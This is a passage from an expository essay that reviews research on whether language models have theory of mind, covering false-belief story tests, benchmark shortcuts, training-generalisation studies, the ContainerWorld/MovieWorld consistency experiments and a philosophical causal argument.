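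That seems right, though the 90% is less impressive than it looks. A story in which Anna recognises the ice cream already includes what she knows, so the model only has to infer that she is delighted because she loves ice cream. GPT-4 needed help inferring what someone knows from what she looks at. That inference is a central part of mindreading, so the failure is more serious than mere ignorance about plastic would have been.

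GPT-4 could sometimes take that step. In Kosinski's popcorn story, when Sam opened the bag and looked inside before reading the label, the same June 2023 version of GPT-4 had her report popcorn 88.5% of the time. It could work out Sam's belief when the story said she looked inside, but not reliably when it had to infer that she had seen the contents. Neither "GPT-4 uses the label rule" nor "GPT-4 tracks beliefs" describes this very well.

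Asking a model to explain its answer is another way to look for a hidden ability. De Haan and colleagues told Claude, with its reasoning off, that Jake had put toys in a shoe box and written the label himself. Claude answered that Jake believed the box contained Nike shoes, because the label would override his memory. When they asked why, Claude changed its answer and said Jake would remember what he had packed. They take this as a sign that Claude had the ability but hadn't used it at first. They may be right, but "Why?" can also be a hint that the answer was wrong, and Claude's reply began by agreeing that they were right to question it. Asking "Why?" after correct answers too would be a fairer check, because it would show how often Claude abandons those.

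### The case against arguing from fragility

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, examine this kind of argument in general. They call it the robustness strategy and compare it to a tutor's doubts about a student who does well on the tutor's own arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. The argument has three steps:

1. A model that has a capability should do well on every type of task for which that capability is enough.
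2. The model fails at such a task.
3. So we should be less confident that it has the capability, which is no longer the best explanation of its successes.

The conclusion is only that our confidence should fall, and Grzankowski and colleagues agree that failures can be evidence of this kind. They deny that a few failures settle the matter, partly because a system can fail at something it is able to do. For example, language models used to miscount the letter *r* in "strawberry" largely because they receive words as tokens rather than letters, so the mistake is weak evidence about whether they can count.

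Another reason is that people make similar mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two" without noticing that it was Noah's Ark. Models make this kind of mistake with an old riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and a surgeon then refuses to operate on his injured son, saying "that boy is my son". The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother, and models have given it even when the story was changed so that the mother died instead. Grzankowski and colleagues suggest that people and models both jump too quickly to an answer they have learned. The transparent bag looks like another case.

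The comparison helps to explain a slip, but it doesn't justify overlooking a failure rate of four in five. We still think people who fall for the Moses question know who built the Ark, because they answer correctly when asked directly. GPT-4's record on the transparent container is more mixed, since it usually answered correctly only when told that Anna recognised the ice cream.

The more often a real mindreader would fail in the same way, the less a failure should lower our confidence that a model tracks beliefs. Suppose we initially think a model is equally likely to track beliefs or to use the label rule, which always fails on transparent bags. If a model that tracks beliefs would miss the transparency one time in five, a failure lowers the probability that this model tracks beliefs from 50% to about 17%. If it would miss the transparency three times in five, the probability falls only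 to about 38%. Experiments like Pi and colleagues' help to estimate how often a model that tracks beliefs would miss the transparency.

Ullman thinks one telling failure should outweigh many successes. He argues that a machine that gets 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 right but fails completely on 213 × 261 has probably memorised its tables, and that we shouldn't average its scores and call it 99% competent. This is a good reason not to average, but it matters how the machine fails. An answer of 55,493 has only one wrong digit, which suggests that the machine can multiply but made a slip, while an answer of 12 suggests that it can't multiply.

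Grzankowski and colleagues also ask how finely to define a capability. If mindreading includes knowing that people usually recognise what they look at, GPT-4 lacked part of it, but the same results look much better for GPT-4 if mindreading only means working out what someone will do given what they know. Including the step from seeing to knowing seems more reasonable, because a mindreader who had to be told what each person knew would be of little use. But knowing which plastics are transparent is surely not part of mindreading, and a fair test should check that knowledge separately.

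### What it means to pass

A model that answers the transparent bag version correctly isn't using the plain label rule. It could still be using a longer rule: answer with the label unless the bag is transparent, the character can't read, someone has told her the truth, or she wrote the label herself. This rule gives the right answer to all four of Ullman's edits to the popcorn story. Companies may also train models on published failures, and Ullman apologised in a footnote for probably making future researchers' work harder by publishing the ones he found.

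Ullman expected later models to pass his edited tasks, so he also argued against the dilemma itself. He wrote that even then one could accept the tests for children and doubt them for machines, because what we think of a behaviour depends on what we think produces it. We can ignore "have a nice day" from a recording triggered by a motion detector, but it would be rude to ignore a person who said it. Like the robot that passes the mirror test, this example defeats the dilemma but gives no reason to think that a particular model is like the recording.

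Ullman would strongly presume that models lack theory of mind, because people readily see minds where there are none. Grzankowski and colleagues would instead presume that something that behaves as if it had a mind probably has one, unless we find a reason to doubt it. They defend this for beliefs and desires but are more cautious about consciousness.

They can therefore still disagree widely after seeing the same result. Suppose a model that tracks beliefs would pass an edited story 80% of the time, and a model that relies on a list of exceptions would pass 40% of the time, because the edit is often on its list. A pass then raises the probability that the model tracks beliefs from 50% to 67% for someone who started at 50%, but only from 5% to about 10% for someone who started at 5%. If the edit is so unusual that the list would cover it just 5% of the time, a pass raises those starting probabilities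 to 94% and 46%. After a few such results, the starting probability would hardly matter.

It is hard to say what makes an edit unusual enough. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that changing the characters' names in a familiar story hardly makes a new test, but that people also rely on earlier experience. We therefore can't require a model to do without it. De Haan and colleagues' see-through shoe box is new in its wording, but it is still a mislabelled see-through container, so a model that had learned to handle Ullman's bag could handle the box the same way.

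Games offer a different kind of evidence. Sohail and colleagues had GPT-5 play rock-paper-scissors, with the moves renamed J, Q and Z, against computer opponents that reasoned to different depths about its choices. Over 40 rounds against each opponent, GPT-5 adjusted its own depth of reasoning to match and did better than the human players. A list of exceptions about labels and bags would not have helped it do this. But a model can predict an opponent's next move from earlier ones without recognising that the opponent has a false belief, which is what Sam's story was meant to test.

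## Stories with belief structures the model has not met

New names and objects, like those in the story of Jake's see-through shoe box, can show whether a model depends on particular words. To find out whether it can work out beliefs in general, researchers have to change the belief structure, which can vary in three ways:

- **Who witnessed which event.** Sally may miss one move of the marble and see the next.
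- **How someone learned of it.** Sally may watch openly or in secret, or Anne may tell her, alone or in front of others. If Anne tells her, Anne knows that Sally knows. If Sally watches through the keyhole, Anne doesn't.
- **How deeply the beliefs are nested.** "Where does Sally think the marble is?" is a first-order question, and "Where does Anne think Sally thinks it is?" is second-order.

A correct answer about a belief structure absent from the training stories is better evidence of mindreading when a simple rule that fits those stories would give a different answer.

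### How many structures there are

A story with *n* characters allows *n*(*n* − 1)^(*k* − 1) different chains of *k* nested beliefs. Any character can come first, and each later place can go to anyone except the character just named, because "Anne thinks that Anne thinks" adds nothing. Four characters and three nested beliefs give 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 chains. The number of possible patterns of who saw what grows even faster. If each of four people can see or miss each of five moves, there are 2²⁰ patterns, about a million.

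These numbers exaggerate how much a model has to learn. Suppose that nobody watches in secret or passes on news, everyone in the room can see who else is there, and nobody suspects moves they didn't see. Then Anne thinks Sally thinks the marble is in the last place where the two of them saw it put. Longer chains work the same way: the answer is the last place where everyone in the chain saw it put together. It depends only on which people the question names, not on their order. With four characters, the difference is large:

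| Nested beliefs | Possible chains | Different groups of people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 12 | 6 |
| 3 | 36 | 10 |
| 4 | 108 | 11 |
| 5 | 324 | 11 |

A model that had learned this rule from chains of three could use it unchanged on chains of four. But the rule fails if Sally secretly watches Anne move the marble to the box. Sally then thinks that Anne thinks it is in the box, while Anne thinks that Sally thinks it is in the basket. Questions about these two beliefs name the same people but have different answers, so adding a secret witness tests generalisation better than adding another "thinks".

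### Searching for stories a model gets wrong

*Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes ExploreToM, a program that builds stories with secret witnesses and with people who are in the room but too distracted to notice what happens. Characters can also enter and leave, move objects, change them (by salting an apple, say) and tell each other things in private or in public. For every action, the researchers programmed when it is possible and how it changes each character's beliefs, including beliefs about other characters' beliefs. The program can therefore calculate the right answers without a language model. A human checker agreed with 99 of 100 answers.

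To find difficult stories, the program uses A* search, a standard method for finding the shortest path through many options. It builds a story three actions at a time, questions the model about the story so far, and calculates *f* = *g* + *h*, where *g* is the share of questions the model got right. To get *h*, the program samples 50 random continuations and takes a tenth of the share that would break the researchers' conditions, such as having exactly three characters. It prioritises the partial stories with the lowest *f*, so it favours those the model is already getting wrong.

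In December 2024, scores on first-order questions across 18 combinations of actions ranged from 0% to 75% for Llama 3.1 70B and from 9% to 77% for GPT-4o. Each model was also tested on stories chosen because it did badly on them. In a random sample that included second-order questions, GPT-4o scored 61% on the stories chosen for it and 68% on those chosen for Llama.

The low scores were real failures, but separating one character's beliefs from another's was not the main difficulty either. About half of the questions had the same answer whichever character they were about, so a model could answer them just by keeping track of the facts. GPT-4o got 37% of these right, compared with 58% of the questions where the characters' beliefs differed.

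### How deep the questions really go

A question can mention many beliefs and still be easy. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" If all four watched the cake's last move together, the answer is the cake's actual location.

They measure depth by counting events. For each belief in the chain (what Amy thinks, what Amy thinks Ben thinks, and so on), they find the latest event that determines it. The number of different events is the question's effective order, which is at most the number of nested beliefs. For "Where does Anne think Sally thinks the marble is?" in the original story, the effective order is two. Anne's moving the marble determines where Anne thinks it is, and Sally's putting it in the basket determines where Anne thinks Sally thinks it is.

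By this measure, only 6.6% of ExploreToM's second-order questions are really second-order. In Hi-ToM, a widely used set of machine-written stories from 2023, three of the 120 fourth-order questions (2.5%) are really fourth-order. For 85% of the 120, the right answer is also the object's actual location or the answer to a shorter version of the question.

You and colleagues then wrote a test of their own, HOPTOM, in which each of 1,000 questions has an effective order equal to its number of nested beliefs. Four leading models had to answer without being told to reason first:

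| Nested beliefs | GPT-6 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.0% | 69.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 62.0% | 33.0% | 34.5% | 49.0% |
| 3 | 58.5% | 42.5% | 41.0% | 32.5% |
| 4 | 32.5% | 16.0% | 17.0% | 14.5% |
| 5 | 36.0% | 21.5% | 16.0% | 14.0% |

Step-by-step reasoning helped only somewhat. With it, GPT-6 Sol correctly answered 42% of the fourth-order and 44% of the fifth-order questions in the half of the test written as narratives. When models answered incorrectly, they often relied on the event that settles a shorter chain of beliefs, as if the question had stopped at Carol before reaching Dan.

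A high effective order doesn't rule out every shortcut. In the original Sally story, a model could ignore Anne, report what Sally thinks, and still be right about what Anne thinks Sally thinks. You et al. therefore separately check whether simpler questions have the same answer.

### Training on some structures and testing on others

Researchers who train a small model themselves can choose which belief structures to leave out of its training. Several groups have done this with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. They rewarded the model for correct answers in the required format.

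In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained five Qwen2.5 models on questions up to the third order and tested them on 600 fourth-order questions. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, rose from 24% to 86%. All five scored between 83% and 95% after training, compared with 46% for GPT-4o.

What the smaller models wrote before answering suggests that their gains did not come from generalisation. As the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on Hi-ToM rose from 41% to 79%, its responses became 88% shorter and often just repeated its final answer. Training on the right answers without any reasoning worked about as well. One of the larger models did write coherent accounts of who knew what, and these helped GPT-4o-mini to answer even with the conclusions removed.

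In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) tried different combinations of Hi-ToM questions on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table shows its accuracy at each order.

| Trained on | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.8% | 48.3% | 29.2% | 34.2% |
| First order only | 75.0% | 56.7% | 38.3% | 27.5% |
| Fourth order only | 35.0% | 52.5% | 73.3% | 85.8% |
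| First to third order | 73.3% | 77.5% | 86.7% | 94.2% |

The model trained on the first three orders did best on the fourth, which it had not been trained on. Training only on the fourth order nearly halved its accuracy on the first. Someone who can work out what Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks should have no trouble working out what Amy thinks. Sarangi and Salam suspected that the model had found a pattern in how the stories were written.

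Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, found such a pattern in Hi-ToM. Naming the place where the object was when the outermost character in the chain left correctly answers 95% of the questions, and 99% of those at the third and fourth orders. Nobody has shown that Sarangi and Salam's model used this rule, but it would explain why the deepest questions became the easiest.

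The training hardly helped outside Hi-ToM. On OpenToM, a set of stories that Sarangi and Salam kept out of training, their models scored between 57% and 62%, compared with 59% before training. Training on the conversations in FANToM raised accuracy on two-option questions about false beliefs from 27% to 91.5%. But when the same model had to list which characters knew something, it scored 41%, slightly below the untrained model's 43%. If it had learned to track what each character knew, it should have improved on both kinds of question.

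Studies conflict on whether training on ExploreToM improves a model's score on Hi-ToM. Sclar and colleagues trained a Llama model on about 80,000 ExploreToM questions, and its Hi-ToM score rose from 30% to 59%. When Zhong and colleagues trained a Qwen model on ExploreToM, it reached about 95% on ExploreToM itself, but its Hi-ToM score fell from 44% to about 35%. The models and training sets differed, so it is hard to tell why the results conflict. Even the rise would be weak evidence of mindreading, since a single rule nearly solves Hi-ToM.

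Zhong and colleagues got more encouraging results from four sets of stories in which they had found no shortcuts. A model with 7 billion parameters scored 89% on OpenToM after reinforcement learning with written reasoning, compared with 83% after training on answers alone and 79% after reinforcement learning without reasoning. Reinforcement learning with reasoning also transferred better to higher-order questions and unfamiliar settings. So small models may generalise better when their training stories can't be solved by shortcuts. But a rule counted as a shortcut only if it beat guessing by at least 20 percentage points, so these stories could still contain weaker shortcuts.

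### A game where only knowledge changes

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, July 2026) proposed a test that uses a coordination game instead of a story. Two copies of a model each receive a profession and the same four words, and they win if they choose the same word without communicating. To do so, they need to find a Schelling point, an option that people can choose independently because it stands out.

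If one player is a tailor and the other a surgeon, the words are "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle". The researchers expect different choices depending on who knows the other's profession:

| Who knows | Expected word | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Both players | stitches | It fits both professions. |
| Only the tailor | scalpel | The surgeon can go only by her own profession, so the tailor has to adapt. |
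| Neither player | bicycle | It favours neither profession. |

Each player also knows what the other knows. Because the words stay the same, a model can't win all three versions by always preferring one kind of word. Fourteen models played ten pairs of professions in each version with each of three instructions, for a total of 1,260 games.

Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word almost every time when at least one player knew the other's profession. When only the tailor knew, most models did so in about 20–30% of games. Two players choosing at random would both pick the expected word in only one game out of 16. The tailor often chose "fabric" or "stitches", overlooking that the surgeon didn't know the tailor's profession.

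When neither player knew, most models succeeded in 10–30% of games if the instructions told them to consider what the other player knew, and almost never without that instruction. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled without it.

The game is a useful change from stories about moved objects, but the results need some caution. Gemini 3.1 Pro also invented the professions and words, so the associations between them may have suited it. There are only ten pairs, two of which match a tailor with a surgeon, and no people have played for comparison. "Bicycle" is not the only sensible choice when neither player knows, since a tailor might pick "stitches" because it goes with both "fabric" and "scalpel". The players are ignorant rather than mistaken, so the game doesn't test whether a model can represent a false belief.

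### Was the structure really new?

Outsiders usually can't check whether a commercial model was trained on a given belief structure, because companies don't publish their training data. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe how researchers write new stories so that models can't rely on memorised wording. These stories may still use belief structures found in the training data, and anyone could have trained on ExploreToM since its release in 2024. The problem is milder but still present in the reinforcement-learning studies, where the researchers chose only the last part of the training.

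Getachew and Saparov (2025), in *Language Models Might Not Understand You*, tried to avoid the problem by generating stories with StorySim, a program that fixes a few key events and fills in the rest at random. In a typical story, eight characters move between rooms over 100 events, and the model must say where one of them thinks another is. They found none of the stories' five-word sequences in C4, a large collection of web text that developers often use for training. GPT-4 correctly answered every question about a five-event copy of the Sally story, but only 75% of questions about random stories of the same length, probably partly because the Sally story was familiar.

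A randomly generated story is new but may still have a familiar structure. In StorySim's basic design, Bob sees where Alice goes, and she later moves again without his knowing. This is Sally's story with Alice in place of the marble and many more movements.

The objection applies mainly to successes, because a structure's presence in the training data might explain a model's correct answers but usually not its wrong ones. GPT-6 Sol's 32.5% on fourth-order questions is therefore hard to dismiss on the grounds that its training data is unknown.

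### Is it only a matter of memory?

Models may also fail deep questions because the questions demand a lot of memory. You et al. also tested people, who couldn't reread the stories. They got only 6.7% of the genuine fourth-order questions right, but 41.7% of control questions at the same depth that had simpler solutions. This was a small pilot with three stories. Still, the low score doesn't show that the participants can't read minds, and a model's failure at the fourth order is similarly weak evidence that it can't.

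Models have the whole story available as they answer, so they don't forget it as people do, but they may still lose track while combining what they have read. In a study by You and colleagues, models therefore only listed who saw each event and who knew about it, and an ordinary program did the rest. GPT-6 Sol's accuracy rose from 42% to 76% on fourth-order questions and from 44% to 90% on fifth-order ones. Evidently the model could often extract the relevant facts. But the program also worked out which event settles each belief, so letting the model answer from its own list would have been a better test of whether it fails because it loses track.

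After the same 100-event story, StorySim asked models either "Where does Bob think Charlie thinks Alice is?" or where Alice went when Bob and Charlie were in the same room as her. Both questions have the same answer, but the models, including GPT-5.4 and several Qwen 3.5 models, did far worse on the one about beliefs. The length of the story can't explain this difference. The factual question does specify which event to look for, though, whereas the belief question requires the model to realise that the last shared sighting matters, a step that a test of mindreading should include.

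A fair test would change the belief structure without changing the story's length, its vocabulary, the number of people and events, or the depth of the question. For example, in one story Sally could watch through the keyhole as Anne moves the marble from the basket to the box, so Anne thinks Sally still believes it is in the basket. In a second story, Sally could watch from the doorway and Anne could wave to her, so Anne thinks Sally believes it is in the box. Sally believes it is in the box both times, so a model that ignored Anne and answered with Sally's own belief would get the first story wrong. People and models should both be able to reread the story and take notes, and a factual question should check that they followed the events. To test generalisation, researchers could then train a model on entirely public text, leaving out every story with a secret witness, and see how it answers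 the keyhole story.

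## ContainerWorld and MovieWorld: testing for one connected theory of mind

A model that got the keyhole story right might still only be able to say where people think things are. Mindreaders also predict what people will do and explain what they have done, and these abilities should be connected. Suppose a model predicts that Sally will look in the basket because she thinks the marble is there. If it is then told only that Sally wants her marble and has gone to the basket, it should infer that she thinks the marble is there. A model that could make the prediction but not the inference would seem to have two separate habits rather than a single understanding of how beliefs lead to actions.

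### What theory-theory asks for

The idea that one body of knowledge lies behind both comes from theory-theory. Its supporters, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, think that people understand one another by using a theory about hidden causes, as scientists do with atoms or gravity. Nobody can see Sally's belief, but a principle such as "people do what they think will get them what they want" connects it to things we can see. We can use the principle to infer an action from beliefs and desires, or to infer a belief or desire from an action.

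Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, turn this into a test for language models. They set three requirements:

- A coherent theory predicts actions by combining the same few things in the same way each time, such as what people want, what they believe and how much effort an action takes.
- An abstract theory applies the same principles to situations that look very different.
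- A consistent theory uses one account of how mental states cause behaviour for both predictions and inferences back from actions.

The theory doesn't have to be human-like. A model might predict that people always choose the food they dislike. If it also inferred that someone who chose an apple dislikes apples, its theory would be wrong about people but consistent.

### Two worlds with 243 situations each

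Muchovej and colleagues wanted situations simple enough to list completely, so they invented two small worlds. In ContainerWorld, John stands in the corner of a room and wants a piece of fruit. In MovieWorld, Alex is at a foreign film festival and doesn't know the language well. Every film lasts two hours, so he can't see both films.

| | ContainerWorld | MovieWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Easier option | A closed box within reach | A film starting in 5 minutes |
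| Harder option | A covered basket about 50 steps away | A film starting in 90 minutes |
| What each may contain | Apples, oranges or both | Action, romance or both |
| What the character likes | Apples, oranges or both | Action, romance or both |

The two options can have 3 × 3 = 9 combinations of actual contents. The character can have nine combinations of beliefs about those contents, true or false, and three combinations of likes and dislikes. That makes 9 × 9 × 3 = 243 situations. For each, the researchers asked GPT-4o which option the character would choose and recorded the probability it gave to each answer.

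They compared the answers with several simple rules. The full rule uses beliefs, desires and cost: John opens the box unless he thinks it contains only fruit he dislikes and the basket contains some he likes. The other rules leave out part of this. The table shows how often GPT-4o's answers matched each of the four rules that fit at least one answer.

| Rule | ContainerWorld | MovieWorld |
|---|---|---|
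| Beliefs, desires and cost | 87.2% | 60.1% |
| Cost only (always the easier option) | 74.1% | 45.3% |
| Desires and cost | 65.8% | 49.0% |
| Beliefs and desires | 28.0% | 25.1% |

The full rule fits best in both worlds, so Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o may have a coherent theory. But the full rule has John open the box in 207 of the 243 situations, or 85%, so a model that always answered "the box" would have agreed with the rule almost as often as GPT-4o did (87%).

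The 36 situations in which John should cross the room are more informative. The percentages imply that GPT-4o had him cross in 34 of them and in 29 situations where he should have stayed. Because the 36 situations include every combination of actual contents, GPT-4o could hardly have got 34 right by looking only at what the containers held, so it seems to have used John's beliefs.

In MovieWorld, GPT-4o had Alex wait for the later film in all 36 situations where he should under the full rule. Its only mistakes were in 97 other situations, where it had him wait when he shouldn't.

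If GPT-4o applied the same theory in both worlds, its answers in one should predict its answers in the other. Muchovej and colleagues also gave it the character's action, asked it to infer his beliefs, his desires, or both at once, and compared those answers across the two worlds.

| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the worlds |
|---|---|
| The action | .48 |
| Beliefs, given desires and the action | .78 |
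| Desires, given beliefs and the action | .18 |
| Beliefs and desires, given the action | .39 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the answers in one world perfectly predicted the answers in the other. Muchovej and colleagues accept that GPT-4o's inferences about beliefs may come from something abstract, but they conclude that its theory of mind as a whole is not abstract.

### Are the two worlds really the same?

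This conclusion depends on the two worlds being logically equivalent, and they may not be. John can take an apple from a box of apples and oranges and ignore the oranges, but Alex can't watch only the action half of an action-romance. If he dislikes romance and thinks a pure action film starts in 90 minutes, it makes sense for him to wait, but the full rule counts waiting as a mistake. If he likes both genres, he might also wait for a film that has both. These two cases cover 36 situations and could account for over a third of GPT-4o's 97 mistakes in MovieWorld.

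The questions also differ. *Large Language Models Show No Coherence Across Different Theory of Mind Tasks* (Muchovej, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and shorter paper on the same experiment, gives their wording. In ContainerWorld, GPT-4o was asked which container John *would* take fruit from, but in MovieWorld it was asked which screening Alex *should* go to, which sounds like a request for advice. Since the prompt also says what is really showing, a good adviser would send Alex to a film he will enjoy, whatever he believes about it. GPT-4o didn't simply do this, because it followed Alex's beliefs in all 36 situations where they called for waiting, but what was really showing may have influenced its other answers.

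A model could apply the same theory of mind in both worlds and still answer identical questions differently. Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026), in *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, compare a theory of mind to a programming language with words such as "knows" and "wants". Thinking about a particular person is like writing a program in this language. A program about someone playing tic-tac-toe also has to include the rules of tic-tac-toe, but those rules are not part of a theory of mind. Neither is knowledge of how tiresome it is to walk fifty steps or wait 85 minutes. If GPT-4o assumed that people at film festivals don't mind waiting, it would make many of the mistakes it made even if its theory of mind were sound.

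A fairer second world would have the same structure as the first. John could choose between a café next door and one across town, each selling tea, coffee or both, and the researchers could check separately how much he minds the walk, according to GPT-4o.

There is also some evidence for a more abstract ability than GPT-4o's answers about films suggest. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) argues that language models rely partly on the same internal machinery to answer questions about minds and to work out what a speaker means.

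### Running the theory backwards

The consistency test needs a way to calculate what a model should infer, given its own predictions. Muchovej and colleagues use Bayes' rule. If *a* is an action and *b* a possible belief, then

P(*b* | *a*) = P(*a* | *b*) P(*b*) / Σ P(*a* | *b′*) P(*b′*),

where the sum runs over all the possible beliefs *b′*. The first factor, P(*a* | *b*), is the model's prediction of how likely the action is under that belief. P(*b*), the prior, is how likely the belief was before the action.

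Suppose John likes apples, dislikes oranges and thinks the basket contains apples. He then crosses the room. A model has predicted that he would cross with probability .9 if he thought the box held only oranges, and .1 otherwise.

| What John thinks the box holds | Prior | Probability of crossing | Product | Probability after he crosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only oranges | .33 | .9 | .30 | .82 |
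| Only apples | .33 | .1 | .03 | .09 |
| Both | .33 | .1 | .03 | .09 |

The products add up to about .37, and dividing each by this sum gives the last column. If the model gives "only oranges" a probability near .82 when asked directly what John believes, its inference fits its prediction.

GPT-4o did badly on this test. In ContainerWorld, its direct answers did not correlate positively with the calculated ones. In MovieWorld, the correlation was .57 for desires, but only .03 for beliefs and .13 for both together.

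However, the test assumes that GPT-4o started with equal priors, as the formulas in the earlier paper in effect do. GPT-4o knew what was really in the box, and might reasonably have thought that people are usually right about such things. If the box holds apples, GPT-4o might give "only oranges" a prior of .1 and the other two beliefs .45 each. The same predictions then lead to .50 instead of .82. A model with different priors would fail the test even if it were consistent. Researchers could avoid this by asking the model what John probably believes before telling it what he does.

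### How consistent could anyone be?

Muchovej and colleagues also ran a more generous test that needs no priors. They had GPT-4o infer a belief or desire from an action, then gave it that belief or desire and checked whether it predicted the same action. GPT-4o passed between 56% and 89% of the time. Because it fell short of 100%, they conclude that its predictions and inferences are "unrelated".

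That doesn't follow, because each set of circumstances appears once with each of the two actions, so random guesses about the character's mind would pass about half the time. Even a perfectly consistent reasoner could not always reach 100%, because some questions have no passing answer. In one, John likes both fruits and crosses the room anyway, which no belief would make him do under the full rule. The same is true if he crosses the room while thinking that both containers hold only apples, because no combination of likes and dislikes would explain it. The last column of this table gives the highest possible score for someone who predicted exactly by the full rule and answered every question.

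| What GPT-4o inferred | ContainerWorld | MovieWorld | Random guesses | Best possible under the full rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 77.6% | 81.1% | 50% | 83% |
| Desires | 57.6% | 83.5% | 50% | 72% |
| Both | 55.6% | 88.9% | 50% | 100% |

GPT-4o can exceed 72% in MovieWorld because it didn't follow the full rule there. It had Alex wait more often, so it could explain his waiting in more situations.

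GPT-4o came close to the best possible score for inferring beliefs in ContainerWorld, and it scored well above chance on every type of inference in MovieWorld. It did poorly on desires and joint inferences in ContainerWorld, though only 18 questions tested joint inference, and it passed 10 of them. These results suggest that GPT-4o's predictions and inferences were related, but much less reliably than they should be if both came from a single theory.

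Nobody gave the same questions to people, so it is unclear whether people would do better. The rules stand in for human judgments, but people are less consistent because they get tired and change their minds. They may also use shortcuts of their own. Some philosophers reject the assumption that explaining an action is just predicting it in reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Kristin Andrews, who argued in 2003 that people can do one without the other. If John crosses the room for no apparent reason, most of us would suppose that he wanted to stretch his legs or look out of the window, though we wouldn't have predicted either.

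Consistency should therefore count toward mindreading, but not as an all-or-nothing requirement. Someone whose explanations had nothing to do with their predictions would hardly be a mindreader. But near-perfect agreement across hundreds of situations is a much stronger demand, and researchers should test how well people meet it before faulting a model for falling short.

### One model in November 2024

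Muchovej and colleagues tested only the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, in November 2024. It had to answer in a fixed format without writing out its reasoning. Their method needs the probabilities of individual tokens, which ruled out models such as Claude 3.5 that didn't provide them. They expected other models to do about as badly, because models have difficulty recovering causes from statistical regularities, but accepted that future models might differ.

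Testing only one model can easily lead to the wrong conclusion about others. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues gave a false-belief task to 41 openly available models and found that 34% were sensitive to what the character knew. Larger models were more sensitive.

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of ContainerWorld and MovieWorld on a newer model, but results on related tasks suggest that GPT-4o is a poor guide to its successors. In the four-container experiment in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence*, GPT-4o gave an average probability of only 43% that the woman would look where she had left her object when the story didn't name the new location, and about 77% when it did. GPT-5 gave almost 100% in every version, even at low reasoning effort. Human adults in an older study with the same design did worse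 than GPT-5 because knowing the new location made them think the woman was more likely to look there.

These predictions all go from beliefs to actions, so they don't show that GPT-5 can reason consistently from actions to beliefs. Reasoning models would need a slightly different test, because once a model has written out its reasoning, the probability of its final word mostly reflects what it has just written. Researchers could ask each question many times and count how often the model gives each answer.

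### Tiehen's causal argument

The philosopher Justin Tiehen thinks that no such rerun could succeed in showing a theory of mind. Tiehen, in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026), argues as follows:

1. No system can learn what causes what purely from statistics about what goes with what.
2. Language models learn purely from such statistics, with no causal assumptions built in.
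3. So language models don't understand causation.
4. A theory of mind is a theory about what mental states cause and what causes them.
5. So language models don't have a theory of mind.

The first three steps come from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal knowledge. The lowest level covers associations, such as the probability of rain given that people have prayed for it, P(rain | prayer). The second covers interventions, such as the probability of rain if someone makes people pray, P(rain | do(prayer)). The highest covers counterfactuals, or what would have happened if things had gone differently.

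Tiehen's example comes from church records in Murcia, Spain, between 1600 and 1836. Rain was 71% more likely on a given day if the church had prayed for it in the previous month. The economists who studied the records think that droughts led people to pray and also tended to end in rain. But the association alone is equally consistent with the prayers causing the rain. Choosing between the two explanations requires a causal assumption that isn't in the statistics.

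In Sally's case, the argument is that a model may learn that "thinks it is in the basket" often goes with "looks in the basket" without understanding that changing her belief would change where she looks. Tiehen uses this to explain why models do well on tests. We can't observe other people's pains and beliefs, so we need a theory to infer them. But the words "pain" and "belief" appear in the training text, so a model can learn which words go together, as in "Joanna is crying because she is in pain", without inferring a hidden cause.

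### Can a model learn about causes from text?

The second step looks weakest. Tiehen's sentence about Joanna contains the word "because", so it expresses a causal link between crying and pain, not just an association. Text contains many such statements, as well as reports of interventions. In many stories, somebody tells a lie, another person believes it, and the reader learns what that person does as a result. A model could not learn whether prayer causes rain from the rainfall records alone, but it can learn the answer from the economists' paper. Most people who know that smoking causes cancer also learned it by reading or hearing about it.

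Tiehen could reply that a reader needs to understand "because" before learning anything from it. In his view, we can define "belief" by what beliefs cause, but the definition takes the idea of a cause for granted. The real disagreement seems to be about whether a system can acquire that idea from text in which people constantly talk about causes. Pearl's point about statistics, that associations between events don't settle which events cause which, leaves that question open.

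Many models also no longer learn only from text that others have written. In reinforcement learning, their training depends on how their own answers turn out, which is closer to intervening than to reading church records. Tiehen acknowledges that Pearl's view is controversial and suggests that readers who doubt it can still consider what would follow if it were true.

The fourth step is theory-theory, which Tiehen takes as a premise. If people instead predict one another by imagining themselves in the other's place, they may not need a theory about causes. Some theory-theorists would also object to this step, because on what the encyclopedia calls "light-duty" versions of their view, talk of beliefs is useful for predicting people but needn't describe causes inside their heads. A model that used beliefs in this way could still meet the encyclopedia's three requirements for mindreading.

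### What a model with a theory of mind would do

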